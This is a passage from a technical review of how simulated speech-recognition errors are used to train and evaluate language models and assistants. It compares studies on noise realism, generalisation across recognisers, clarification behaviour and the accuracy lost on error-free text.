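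Drawing whole words from the recogniser's own alternatives, which is closer to what the recogniser does, gave only 81.2%, perhaps because such a list has too little variety. (The figure is identical to the baseline's score on the tuning data, so it may be a copying mistake.)

### Recognisers that the simulator never saw

In Cui and colleagues' English-to-Chinese test, BLEU rose by 4.5 points on transcripts from a recogniser that had played no part in training the error generator, compared with 3.8 points on transcripts from the recogniser used to train it. A generator that had learned only the quirks of one recogniser should have helped little with another, so some of what it learned was evidently common to both.

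Jung and colleagues made this the main question of their study. They used errors from DeepSpeech to train a GPT-2 generator and their own simulator, which damages every word with equal probability. The test transcripts came from running a different recogniser on the human recordings in ASR-GLUE. A third simulator, also a GPT-2 generator, was trained on that recogniser's errors.

The generator trained on output from the recogniser used in the test beat the one trained on DeepSpeech output in all nine comparisons, which covered three tasks at three noise levels. At the loudest noise level, on the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy was 70.2% for a model trained on written text, 71.0% with the DeepSpeech generator and 74.0% with the matching one. Jung and colleagues' own simulator reached 76.9% without training on that recogniser's output, but on film reviews it trailed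 the matching generator at two of the three noise levels.

They also tested on the same spoken questions that Tam and colleagues used. Their system chose the right piece of information 66.4% of the time, compared with 57.1% with the DeepSpeech generator. Without the equal-probability rule, which motivates the paper, the score fell to 63.2%, so the rule accounts for about a third of the lead. A rival system trained partly on synthetic speech and its transcripts scored 60.5%. The comparison includes no model trained only on written text, so it is unclear how much any of these simulators helped.

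### Learning when to ask again

Simulated errors can also be used to train an assistant to decide when to check a request. Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues trained one assistant with errors from noisy synthetic speech and another with a confusion table, then ran both on 2,400 simulated conversations that used recognition output from real users. Both completed requests correctly far more often than an assistant that never asked questions. The assistant trained with the confusion table caught 51% of the misunderstood requests, compared with 41% for the other, but it also asked more questions.

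Sixteen people at Amazon then talked to both assistants, once with quiet background speech and once with loud. Both assistants received an average rating of 3.09 out of 5. The one trained with the confusion table was rated higher in quiet conditions (3.38 against 3.06) and lower in loud ones (2.81 against 3.13). These gaps may reflect a real difference, which a study with so few people could easily miss.

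### Where crude noise worked better

The clearest evidence against the need for realism comes from speech recognition itself. A recogniser can output thousands of candidate transcripts, and a language model can re-rank them by how plausible each word is after the words before it. Some of those earlier words are wrong, so it makes sense to train the language model on text with errors added. *Text Augmentation for Language Models in High Error Recognition Scenario* (Beneš and Burget, 2021) tested this on recordings of dinner parties, where almost half of the words come out wrong.

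| Training text of the re-ranking model | WER on the evaluation recordings |
|---|---|
| No re-ranking with this model | 48.8% |
| Correct text | 47.7% |
| Random edits at fixed overall rates | 46.9% |
| Confusion table from the training recordings | 47.7% |
| Confusion table from the development recordings | 48.0% |

Training on random edits gave the best result, and confusion tables built from the recogniser's actual mistakes gave no improvement. The random edits resembled real errors only in their rates. The rates that worked best were about 23% substitutions and 15% deletions, close to the recogniser's own 26% and 17%, but the replacement words came from anywhere in the vocabulary.

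Beneš and Burget found that random edits still helped more than confusions from the table when they damaged no more text, and that removing rare confusions from the table made no difference. They suspect that real confusions are too predictable to teach the model much. Corrupting the word to be predicted while leaving the earlier words intact brought over half of the gain, although this resembles no recognition error. A final round of training on correct text always helped. They conclude that the noise works mostly as regularisation, which means that it stops a model from memorising its training text.

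It is unclear how far this carries over to assistants. The language model had only about half a million words of training text, so memorising was a serious risk, and on an easier task with a WER of 10% the gain was only 0.1 points. In Cui and colleagues' translation tests, the most realistic simulator clearly performed best.

Realistic background noise also seems to work better in training. *NOPE-HYPE* (2026) trains two models to translate English speech into Hindi, adding different background sounds to the recordings. Training with noise from an acoustic simulator worked about as well as using noise recorded in twelve real environments, while two kinds of artificial hiss worked less well.

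### The cost on error-free text

Training on errors can make a model worse at reading correct text, which fails the criterion of Ruan and colleagues. Results vary widely. Each cell in the table gives the score after training on correct text, then the score after training on simulated errors. The rows for Jung and colleagues give scores for the loudest noise.

| Test | Faulty transcripts | Error-free text |
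|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, English to German (MSLT) | 13.9 → 20.2 | 26.2 → 26.6 |
| Cui and colleagues, English to Chinese (MSLT) | 28.2 → 32.0 | 45.3 → 44.4 |
| Jung and colleagues, does the sentence answer the question? | 70.2 → 76.9 | 90.0 → 86.0 |
| Jung and colleagues, film reviews | 79.1 → 82.4 | 93.5 → 91.6 |
| Jung and colleagues, does one sentence follow from another? | 45.8 → 56.6 | 78.6 → 60.7 |

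The 18-point loss in the last row is weak evidence, because the percentages fit a test of only 28 sentences, which would make it a loss of five. The gain in that row is also weak evidence, since guessing between two answers would score about 50%.

A loss of 4 points on the question task matters if a model reads both typed and spoken questions. In the loudest noise, training on errors improves the overall score only if more than about 37% of the questions are spoken. With the quietest recordings, it gained only 1.1 points, so almost 80% of the questions would have to be spoken.

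Some of the loss in performance on correct text is probably avoidable. Wang and colleagues and Cui and colleagues kept the correct text in the training data alongside the damaged copies, and their models lost little or no performance. Jung and colleagues describe converting the written training texts into faulty ones, so their models may have seen fewer correct examples. Ruan and colleagues' classifier got worse on reference text when it trained only on real transcripts, but not when it trained on both kinds of text.

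### Large language models

The models that showed these drawbacks are far smaller than those in current assistants. Some recent work trains large language models on simulated errors, but to make them better at writing transcripts rather than at acting on faulty ones. *Text-only adaptation in LLM-based ASR through text denoising* (2026) adapts a speech recogniser to a new subject without recordings. In this recogniser, Llama 3.2, a language model with three billion parameters, writes the final text. The method randomly substitutes and repeats letters in written texts and trains Llama to restore the originals. The repetitions imitate a pattern in what the audio part of the recogniser passes to Llama.

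*No Audio, No Transcripts, No Problem* (2026) builds on this method and reports a different kind of drawback. If the model trains only on damaged texts from the new subject, it loses the link between speech and text that it needs to recognise speech. The paper's remedy is to mix in damaged texts from the original subject. Some of these contain noise derived from how the recogniser processes real audio. The paper calls this noise "optimal" and treats random edits as an easier approximation.

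For lip-reading, *Curriculum-Based Noise Adaptation for Phoneme-to-Text Reconstruction in Visual Speech Recognition* trains first on random phoneme errors and then on errors the system really makes.

A current assistant probably would not gain much from training on faulty requests. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of such training shrank from 3.9 points to 0.3 when BERT replaced the small network, presumably because BERT had already learned enough about language to handle the recoverable errors. A large language model has learned far more. Training also would not help with requests whose key word is lost, and Jung and Choi's warning in the prompt did not help with those either.

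### Why a test has to meet a stricter standard

A training set needs to contain the errors that a model will meet, but their proportions matter less, and a few errors that no recogniser would make do little harm if enough correct text remains. In a test, every proportion enters the score:

score = Σₑ (share of requests with error type e) × (accuracy on requests with error type e)

As a made-up example, suppose an assistant correctly handles 90% of requests with a misspelled word and 40% of those with a missing name. If 20 of every 100 faulty transcripts have a misspelling and 80 have a missing name, it gets 50% of them right. If a simulator reverses those proportions, the assistant gets 80% right. A model trained on the simulator's transcripts would still see examples of both kinds of error.

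Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues' noisy synthetic speech contained too many deletions, so using it as a test would have greatly exaggerated the damage from recognition errors. But people gave an assistant trained on it the same average rating as one trained with the more realistic confusion table.
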